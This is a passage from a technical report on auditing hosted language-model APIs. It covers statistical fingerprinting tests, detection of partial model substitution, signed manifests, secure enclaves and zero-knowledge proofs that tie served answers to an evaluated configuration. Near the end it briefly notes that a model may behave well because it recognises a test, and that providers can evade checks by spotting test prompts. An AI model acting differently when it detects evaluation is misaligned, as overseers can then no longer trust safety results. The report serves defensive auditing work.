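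Suppose the prompt is "heads or tails?" and $k$ is 1 when two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The reference returns heads half the time, and the endpoint returns heads 90% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.5, two endpoint answers agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and a reference answer agrees with an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is $0.5 + 0.82 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.32$. For longer texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character.

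Small samples can give a positive MMD by chance even when $P = Q$. A permutation test estimates how large the MMD is likely to be by chance. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real grouping gives a larger MMD than 95% of the random ones, the tester rejects $P = Q$ at the 5% level.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a text.) It detected every swap between different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it missed about a quarter of the time. The test's power depends heavily on the case, and it stayed below 20% when Cai and colleagues tried the test on 8-bit copies of smaller models.

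In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of the original weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, since either is a normal way to run the model. They flagged eleven. The test's false-alarm rate was at most 1%, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected on average among the 31 endpoints. The flagged endpoints included all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's, but none from Azure, Deepinfra or Together AI. Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, which they disclosed.

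One Perplexity endpoint's outputs were about as far statistically from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, were. This suggests that the host served a different model, although a host using the right weights could produce the same pattern by ignoring the requested temperature, and the endpoint's answers also seemed less varied than those from Meta's weights. Statistical distance is also only a rough guide to quality. On a programming test, it explained 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints.

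### One answer per prompt

Model Equality Testing needs several answers to the same prompt, and a provider could notice the repetition. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per prompt, so the tester can send ordinary user questions. But the tester also has to run a copy of the model, which limits the method to open-weight models.

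For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the endpoint and, say, 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score them all. For each token in an answer, the local copy orders every possible next token from most to least likely, and the tester records the actual token's place in that list. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these places, so unusual wording scores high. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.73.

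When the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $u_k$ is the $k$-th smallest rank, and $(k - 0.5)/n$ is where that rank would lie if the ranks were evenly spaced. The tester flags the endpoint if a value this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

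This test had more power than the MMD test, for the same number of requests, against quantized copies, fine-tuned copies, hidden system prompts and outright swaps. Zhu and colleagues gave the reference and the endpoint identical settings in these experiments, an advantage that outside testers often lack.

### Watching one endpoint over time

Detecting change doesn't require the weights, but the tester has to keep asking, so cost matters more. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The returned values fluctuate a little, so they average each token's log probability over a number of requests and calculate

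$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the earlier and later periods. A permutation test then gives the probability of such a gap by chance.

Tracking log probabilities was sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning in small models. Sending one request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for a version of Model Equality Testing on the same schedule. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

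Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints in this way and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Real changes are so rare that an ordinary 5% test would be useless here. Run every hour on an unchanged endpoint, it would raise

$$8{,}760 \times 0.05 = 438$$

false alarms a year, about 500 for every suspected change. They therefore counted a change only when $S$ rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum.

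Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the researchers followed from June to December 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis counted many configuration tags under that name the next spring, and they argue that these imply enough variation to defeat fingerprints that treat a model's answers as a direct stand-in for the model. The log probabilities suggest that the model's behaviour varies less than the tags imply, but they aren't conclusive, because the two periods don't overlap and the 12-deviation rule ignores small shifts.

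*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, and a slight change to the weights makes no visible difference. At a border input, tiny rounding differences determine which token the model produces, so both appear when the tester repeats the prompt. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears. In the paper's mathematical analysis, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for ordinary prompts and grows without limit for border inputs.

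The simplest decision rule flags a change if some token appears only in the earlier answers or only in the new ones. With two equally likely tokens, three new answers will all be the same with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$, so this rule would often raise a false alarm. Chauvin and colleagues instead use five border inputs, with 50 earlier answers and three new ones for each, and average the differences in token frequencies. On altered copies of small models, this method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing came close to that accuracy only at $67 a year.

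They found border inputs for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B.

Border inputs are specific to each model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after every change. The Stability Monitor of Leshin and colleagues avoids this by using the same prompts for every endpoint. It collects 800 answers of a few tokens each, and turns every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt it then estimates the energy distance

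$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2E\lVert X-Y\rVert - E\lVert X-X'\rVert - E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The formula has the same structure as the MMD, but the signs are reversed because its terms measure distance instead of similarity. In the heads-or-tails example, with a distance of 1 between different answers, the result is again $2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.18 = 0.32$. Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all prompts and runs a permutation test against a baseline fingerprint.

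To deal with repeated testing, the system gathers evidence over time in e-values, which are scores whose expected value is at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. A very high score is therefore rare without a change, no matter how often the tester looks. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint its new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested Stability Monitor on five deliberate changes to models they hosted themselves, taking a new fingerprint every hour. They changed the model family, the model version, the serving software, the precision (from 16-bit to 8-bit) and the temperature (from 0.7 to 0.6). Stability Monitor detected the first four changes on the next fingerprint, but took 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours, to detect the temperature change. It raised no false alarms around these changes, but the trial was too small to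 show how often false alarms would occur over months.

The fingerprints could also distinguish hosts of the same Kimi K2 version, since each host's answers most resembled its own earlier answers. A difference between two hosts is therefore weak evidence that their weights differ.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can also send just a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Suppose each answer gets a score with a standard deviation of 1, and the substitute's average is higher by one standard deviation. If the substitute writes a share $\rho$ of the answers, the overall average rises by only $\rho$. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power then needs about

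$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\rho}\right)^2$$

answers. The first number is the cutoff that a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time, and the second is the extra margin that puts 80% of tests above the cutoff. Full substitution needs about 6 answers, and 10% substitution about 620. At 1%, the tester would need about 62,000. All these figures double if the tester also has to estimate the reference average from an equally large sample.

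In 2025, a fault at Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its peak. If the misrouted answers had differed from correctly routed ones by one standard deviation, an outsider would have needed about 97,000 answers to detect the fault at the start but only about 240 at the peak.

Cai and colleagues measured the same effect with the MMD test by mixing answers from large Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. By the formula, detecting a 20% mixture takes 25 times as many answers as detecting full substitution.

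A test can do better if it looks for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, build on the fact that a host's choice of settings tends to affect all the answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few answers that the advertised model would hardly ever write. The tester needs the open weights and runs each returned answer through them to calculate

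$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

The surprisal $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives to token $t$ at temperature $T$. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that position. An answer with $z = 3$ is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

The tester doesn't know the host's real settings, so API-TAIL chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's $z$ scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of harmless settings. It then counts the answers with $z$ above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the researchers generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then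 used the highest. With 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the type of request. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so a good share of those must have $z$ above 3 for the test to flag the endpoint.

The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then mixed in real answers from other models. The table shows how often API-TAIL detected 10% substitution with 200 requests:

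| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
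| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

In 13 of the 16 settings, the power was at least 69%. The three failures all involved the previous release of the advertised model. With longer answers from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL almost never detected that release, with a power of only 7% even at 25% substitution. This is a serious safety gap because a provider might naturally keep running the previous release, which may have weaknesses that the new one has fixed.

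API-TAIL's low false-alarm rate also depends on the list of legitimate configurations. Some hosts apply penalties for repeating words. When the researchers left these penalties out of the list, they wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of tests on short answers. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt still failed 79% of the tests on short answers and 99% on longer ones.

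Mei and colleagues applied the same requirement to the MMD and rank tests, whose thresholds then had to cover all the legitimate configurations. Both tests lost all their power against 10% substitution, which shows how much a test's power depends on knowing how the host runs the model. The good results of Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this, since they assumed known settings.

The list reflects a judgement about what counts as the same model. It includes 4-bit copies, so API-TAIL is meant to accept them, even though some 4-bit copies of small models refuse harmful requests less often than the originals. Gao and colleagues accepted only 32-bit and 16-bit copies. A tester who wants to carry over a safety result should use their stricter definition, or first run the safety tests on every configuration in the list.

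### Closed models and unknown substitutes

The weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude aren't public, so testers have to use the developer's own API as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this to check relays, companies that resell access to many models. Its test uses simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as picking a number, letter or colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. Once the reference answers had been stored, a check with five questions and 250 requests in total cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced. The test detected most of the 240 possible swaps among 16 models.

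For each question, the test computes a p-value, the probability of such a large difference by chance. It then combines the p-values, giving the smallest the most weight. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005. A substitute model can therefore fail the test by differing on only one question.

Miao and colleagues can also use stored fingerprints of other models to estimate which substitute best fits the answers and what share of requests it handled. Their evidence for this comes from simulations, and they assume the relay sends the same share of every kind of request to the substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do something similar with random numbers and strings. Their method runs a small pilot to decide how many requests it needs, which raised the share of audits that met their target from 73%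 to 87% for the same budget.

For agents, tool choices may be a better sign of a model change than text. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how often a model chooses each tool in fixed situations, and compares it with the reference using a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test.

Resellers sometimes fail such tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial resellers of closed models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both answered differently from the official models on a mathematics test and a science test. The researchers caution that passing would not have proved that a reseller was serving the official model, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

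These tests cannot show whether the developer's own endpoint runs the model described in its system card. If OpenAI changed GPT-5 on its own endpoint, the reference answers would change too, and a reseller serving the changed model would still match them. Testers can compare the official endpoint's current answers with earlier ones, but the earliest they can collect usually date from the release, after the developer ran most of the tests in the card. A developer could narrow this gap by publishing a fingerprint of the evaluated snapshot, with the prompts and settings used to produce it, but outsiders would have to trust that the fingerprint came from that snapshot.

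### After an alarm

A failed test shows that the answers changed, but not why. New weights, a new system prompt, a different chip or a different temperature can all cause the same failure. Even a detailed pattern can mislead. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked through log probabilities, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

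The size of a detected change is also a poor guide to its importance for safety. A test that detects one step of fine-tuning will flag many changes that have no effect on refusals. More worryingly, it can miss changes that matter, because a fingerprint reveals changes only in the parts of the system that its prompts reach. If a provider loosens a biology filter or starts routing only emotional conversations to another model, the system's reply to the letter "x" and the numbers it picks most often will stay the same.

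Cheap monitoring is therefore most useful as a trigger for further testing, which is how Chauvin and colleagues recommend using it. When an alarm goes off, the evaluator can repeat the original safety test if the provider's terms allow it. Evaluators should also repeat a small set of safety prompts on a schedule, because some important changes will never set off the alarm. Providers could run the same monitoring on their own live services and would learn more from it, because they can check an alarm against their record of changes.

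All these methods can fail if a provider recognises the test questions and treats them differently. Using ordinary-looking prompts and keeping the questions secret make this harder but don't rule it out. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software-only method was reliable against a determined provider. API-TAIL and the relay tests have since made honest changes and careless substitutions much cheaper to detect, but they don't overturn that conclusion.

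Some cooperation from the provider makes the evidence stronger. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a trusted auditor prepares a secret statistical mark for each model in advance, and the provider's system adds it to the summaries of the model's reasoning. The auditor can later check a summary for the right mark without access to the provider's machines. However, the check covers only the summary, and a different model could have written the answer that the user relies on.

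## Proving which model answered with hashes, secure hardware and cryptography

Querying a model can reveal that something has changed, but it can't prove that an answer came from the configuration in a system card. Proof requires the provider to fix the configuration before the evaluation and attach evidence to each answer, which outsiders can't do themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted language models and found no cryptographic or hardware method that customers could adopt on their own to protect themselves against the provider.

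### From a hash to a receipt

A hash identifies one file, while a served system has many parts. The provider can hash each part, list the hashes in a manifest and sign it. If part $i$ has content $x_i$, then

$$h_i = H(s_i \,\|\, x_i), \qquad m = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_k),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two strings, and $s_i$ is a secret random number. Without $s_i$, an outsider could guess a short system prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matches. The provider has to reuse the same $s_i$ for as long as the part stays the same, or an unchanged part would look like a new one. The final hash $m$ identifies the whole configuration and is short enough to print in a system card.

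The weights are the slowest part to hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes them on the graphics chip (GPU) while they load. It uses a Merkle tree, which involves cutting the file into blocks, hashing each block, and then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. The GPU can process many blocks at once, which made checking a model up to 269 times faster than on an ordinary processor.

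With a manifest in place, the chain of custody has five steps:

1. The provider publishes the signed manifest in a public log.
2. The evaluator tests that configuration and cites $m$ in the report.
3. The server hashes each part as it loads and refuses to start if a hash is wrong.
4. Each answer comes with a signed receipt that contains $m$ and hashes of the prompt and the answer.
5. The user compares the $m$ on the receipt with the $m$ in the report.

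Every reader has to see the same log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the "split view" attack, in which the log's operator shows different histories to different readers. Readers or independent witnesses can detect this by comparing copies of the log.

### A change to the system prompt

Suppose that an evaluator tests a chatbot on 1 March. On 10 March the provider deletes a sentence from the system prompt that told the model to direct people in distress to a helpline, and leaves everything else alone. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

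| Part | Evaluated on 1 March | Served from 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 04ba | 04ba |
| System prompt | e93d | **51f0** |
| Safety filters | b7a2 | b7a2 |
| Routing policy | 3f68 | 3f68 |
| Serving software | c015 | c015 |
| Whole manifest ($m$) | a2c8 | **d66b** |

A user who gets an answer on 11 March can run four checks. The first three show that the signatures on the evaluation report and the receipt are genuine, and that the prompt and answer match their hashes on the receipt. The fourth fails because the receipt contains d66b, while the report cites a2c8.

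The user compares the two manifests line by line, finds that only the system prompt differs, and can work out which results to stop relying on. A self-harm score measured with the old prompt no longer applies, but a score for the same weights without any system prompt is still valid for those weights. The two scores can differ widely, as they did for Claude Fable 5. The hashes can't show whether the edit was important, because correcting a comma would make the same check fail.

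The fourth check only works if the receipt reflects what the server loaded. If the provider writes the receipts itself, it can keep putting a2c8 on them after the edit, and all four checks will pass. Users then still have to trust the provider for each answer, but a signed manifest is a more precise promise than a model name, and it would be useful evidence if the provider were later caught breaking it.

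### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The chip contains a secret signing key from its maker. When software starts in the enclave, the chip hashes it and can then sign a statement containing that hash, called an attestation. A user checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with the expected value.

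The chip's own hash covers the software and settings present at the start. Weights and prompts often arrive later, so the attested program has to hash them. Users can trust the result because the attestation covers that program. In the example, the program would calculate 51f0 for the new prompt and put d66b on the receipt. To make the program write a2c8 instead, the provider would have to alter it, and the attestation would show the change.

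*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that covers both the evaluation and later use. For the evaluation, the provider sends encrypted weights to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that contains hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The auditor never sees the weights, and the provider never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them.

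To serve users, a second enclave downloads that record and loads the weights, and it shuts down if their hash is wrong. The user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a new attestation that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. The user then compares this attestation with the public log. There is no separate entry for a hidden system prompt, so a commercial version would need to add one or build the prompt into the attested software.

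Some enclaves are too small for a large model, so Schnabl and colleagues give the provider the option of quantizing it inside an enclave, which attests that the smaller copy came from the full model. They suggest that the provider can then audit the copy and serve the original, treating the audit as a valid approximation. This weakens the link between the audited model and the served one, because the attestation doesn't prove that the copy behaves like the original, and 4-bit copies don't always do so.

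The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering knowledge, summaries and toxic chat. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the $2.61 cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining increase came from not using a GPU.

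Newer chips such as NVIDIA's H100 GPU remove much of that penalty with a built-in secure mode. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements by Cai and colleagues in which this mode reduced an H100's output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request. At those rates, the slowdown is no longer a strong objection to secure hardware, although converting a large service would still take a lot of engineering.

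*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends the method to agents. For each task, the system attests a list of the tools and system calls the agent may use, and a monitor blocks everything else. It also records each action in a chain of hashes. Several regulators can independently check the same record without seeing the weights. The attestations add less than 1% to the running time.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

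A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. After answering, it computes a proof that those weights produced the answer from the prompt, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how cryptographic proofs of a model's calculation work and why they are slow. The provider writes the calculation as equations in exact arithmetic and commits to the intermediate values. The checker then issues random challenges, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. With sumcheck, a common technique, checking a sum of $2^{20}$ terms (about a million) takes only 20 short rounds. But the provider still has to process every term, on chips designed for fast, approximate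 arithmetic.

Proving times have fallen quickly. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the length and number of texts. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

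Solberg's proofs are meant for open models because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in windows of 1,024 tokens. But by default, each proof checks only the token that follows the window.

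Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version doesn't behave exactly like the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two Qwen3 models, scores on a knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. The conversion seems to preserve ability well, but these results don't show whether it preserves refusals. A provider would have to run its safety tests on the whole-number version and then serve that version to users.

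Song avoids this problem by proving ordinary floating-point inference within set rounding limits. The commitment also covers the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for picking tokens, so it is close to a full manifest. In a test on a small Qwen3 model, the checker accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 forgeries, including one with an altered system prompt.

Proving one answer from this 0.6-billion-parameter model took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as producing it. The guarantee is also looser, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song considers the default limit acceptable because common ways of saving money, such as swapping the model, affect far more than half of the computation. The method would be a poor safeguard against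 someone who wanted to alter a few important words.

In August 2026 the company Attestable, unrelated to the Attestable Audits prototype, announced proofs for Google's Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on one H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system handled up to 16,000 tokens and converted the matrix multiplications to whole-number arithmetic. The company had not named its proof method, so outsiders could not examine its security.

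### Activation commitments and recomputation

Two approaches need less computation but provide less certainty. With activation commitments, the provider commits to the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and a checker later examines a sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a version for Llama-2-7B in which committing to a whole run takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The provider then reveals the values along a sampled path through the network and the weights needed to check them. This is a drawback for a closed model because every check exposes some of its weights. Another scheme, *TensorCommitments* (2026), adds 0.97% to the provider's work.

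TOPLOC commits to less data. According to *VeriLLM* (2025), it stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, derived from the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. To check them, someone with the weights has to run the model again, and the comparison allows for small numerical differences between machines.

A checker can also test logged answers if the provider records the full prompt, the settings and the random seed used to choose each token. Without generating the answer again, the checker can pass the recorded text through the model once and test whether each token is the one the seed should have produced. Rounding will cause a few mismatches, but a different model will cause many more. Song reports that DiFR, a method of this kind, separated 4-bit copies from originals almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999 (guessing gives 0.5).

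The Verde system makes exact matches possible by forcing every machine to calculate in the same order, but this slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%, according to Song. Allowing a small number of mismatches makes more sense for most purposes.

| Method | Reported cost | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues' prototype) | About 48 times GPU inference | Trust in Amazon |
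| H100 in secure mode | 2.9% to 15.4% less output | Trust in the chip makers |
| Solberg's proofs, 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times inference | The proof and the public commitment |
| Song's proofs, 0.6 billion parameters | About 103 times inference | The proof and the public commitment |
| *TensorCommitments* | 0.97% of one pass through the model | The commitment and sampled values |
| Recomputing a logged answer | About one pass through the model | The weights, full prompt and seed |

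### Checking a sample

A provider doesn't have to prove every answer. Suppose it has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. If it serves the wrong configuration for a share $q$ of answers, and the auditor checks a random share $s$ of $N$ answers, the auditor finds at least one bad answer with probability

$$1 - (1 - qs)^N \approx 1 - e^{-qsN}.$$

With $q = 1\%$, $s = 1\%$ and $N = 30{,}000$, this is about 95%. The auditor checks around 300 answers. A test of the text's average style would need far more answers to detect substitution this rare.

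At Song's current speed, proving 1% of answers would still roughly double the provider's computing bill. With Solberg's system, it would add 40% to 50%, and recomputing 1% of logged answers would add about 1%. The calculation assumes that each check is reliable and that the bad answers are among those the auditor samples from. A provider that gives one customer a different system could escape detection if the auditor rarely samples that customer's answers.

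### What exists in service

Some parts of the chain, such as Replicate's hashed model versions, are already in use. Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue using a shared standard for model signing. Servers rarely check such signatures automatically. Kliukovkin proposed that KServe, a widely used program for running models, refuse to load files with the wrong hash, but KServe had not adopted this when the paper appeared.

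Speed is not a good reason to skip the check, because hashing a model while it downloads added less than 0.1% to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements. A separate check afterwards added up to 53%. A check at loading doesn't detect later changes. Another program with access to the files could still change them, and restarting only the main program doesn't repeat the check.

Companies have put more effort into keeping users' prompts private than into proving which model answered. Microsoft offers confidential inference on Azure, and Shiina and colleagues mention similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Private AI Compute gives a machine its credentials only after comparing its attestation with "internal reference values", according to a technical brief that noze quotes. In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched a design that releases decryption keys only to machines with the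 right start-up measurements.

These systems use much of the technology that a chain of custody needs, but they mainly control who can read the data. A customer also needs the reference values and an evaluation report that cites them. Ordinary usage logs are not a substitute for these. For example, a customer can turn on logging of prompts and answers on Amazon Bedrock, but the log proves only that a call took place, not which weights produced the answer.

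### Where the chain can still break

Attestation can correctly link a user's answer to an evaluation score, but that score may still be misleading if the test questions were too easy or the model behaved well because it recognised the test. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, attestation supports the referential assertion but not the substantive one.

The chain also covers only what runs inside the attested boundary. Suppose a provider attests a strong model and its fallback but runs the router on an ordinary server. Each receipt would correctly identify the model that answered, but the router could send three times as many requests to the fallback as it did during the evaluation without any check failing. To prove that it applies the tested routing rule, the provider has to run the router in secure hardware too.

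Filters outside the boundary cause a similar problem. If a filter rewrites an answer after the enclave signs it, the answer no longer matches the receipt. But if the provider switches off a filter that used to block dangerous answers, the signed answers reach the user unaltered and pass every check. Song's first version doesn't cover separate classifiers, though a provider could commit to them as additional models.

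A search index has to keep changing to stay useful, so retrieval can't stay fixed. The manifest can identify the search software, and the receipt can include a hash of the passages that the model received. If somebody keeps those passages, an evaluator can later repeat the request with the same text. The hash doesn't show that the passages were true or harmless, and an evaluation from March is weak evidence of how the model handles a malicious page written in June.

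Secure hardware also requires users to trust the hardware and the company that vouches for it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's secure mode protects against, and Duddu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. This is a serious limitation because the company a user wants to check often controls the building that houses the machines. With Nitro, Amazon both owns the machines and vouches for the hardware. Running the same audit on several makers' chips would help users who distrust one of them, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

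Someone also has to publish the expected hashes. If the provider can replace a2c8 with d66b on the official list without telling the evaluator, every check passes again. The evaluator should therefore sign the value that belongs to the report. Outsiders also need to know what the attested program does. Schnabl and colleagues would publish its source code and build instructions so that anyone can rebuild it and compare the hash.

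### Secrecy, safety fixes and private auditors

Providers have some good reasons to resist publishing a manifest. It keeps prompts and filters secret but reveals when they change, so attackers could take a new filter hash as a signal to retry old attacks. The added risk seems small, since determined attackers can keep probing a system anyway.

A more serious concern is that users would have to wait for urgent safety fixes if every new manifest needed a full evaluation before release. Unless a law or contract requires testing first, the provider can avoid this delay by publishing the new manifest immediately, marking it as untested, and adding results when they are ready. Users then know that the old score is out of date.

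A large service could also have too many manifests to evaluate, since it may run on several kinds of chips and update its software often. Evaluators should therefore cite only the hashes each result depends on. Results from a test of the bare weights would still apply after the system prompt changed. For a new chip or software build, comparing the old and new setups on the same prompts could show whether they are close enough for the old results to apply.

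For most services, an auditor with private access is probably the best next step. Under a confidentiality agreement, the provider would give the auditor the weights, the logs and the secret numbers behind the manifest. Consenting users, and testers who look like ordinary customers, would send the auditor their receipts. The auditor would pick some at random and recompute the answers on machines the provider doesn't control. Sampling from these receipts matters because a provider that selected the logs itself could leave out answers it wanted to hide.

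Such an audit would cost little more than the computation for the sampled answers and the auditor's time. It could also cover filters and routing rules, which today's proofs mostly leave out. The public would have to trust the auditor, who depends on the provider for access and perhaps for fees. Secure hardware reduces that dependence and is worth its extra cost where a wrong configuration could do serious harm. One example is a model that relies on filters to withhold help with biological weapons.

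## Rules on when a change needs notice or a new evaluation

A provider that can prove which configuration answered a request may still have no reason to tell anyone when it changes that configuration. The law can give it one, but most current rules define duties in terms of a "model" without specifying how much of the served system that word covers.

### One model with many snapshots

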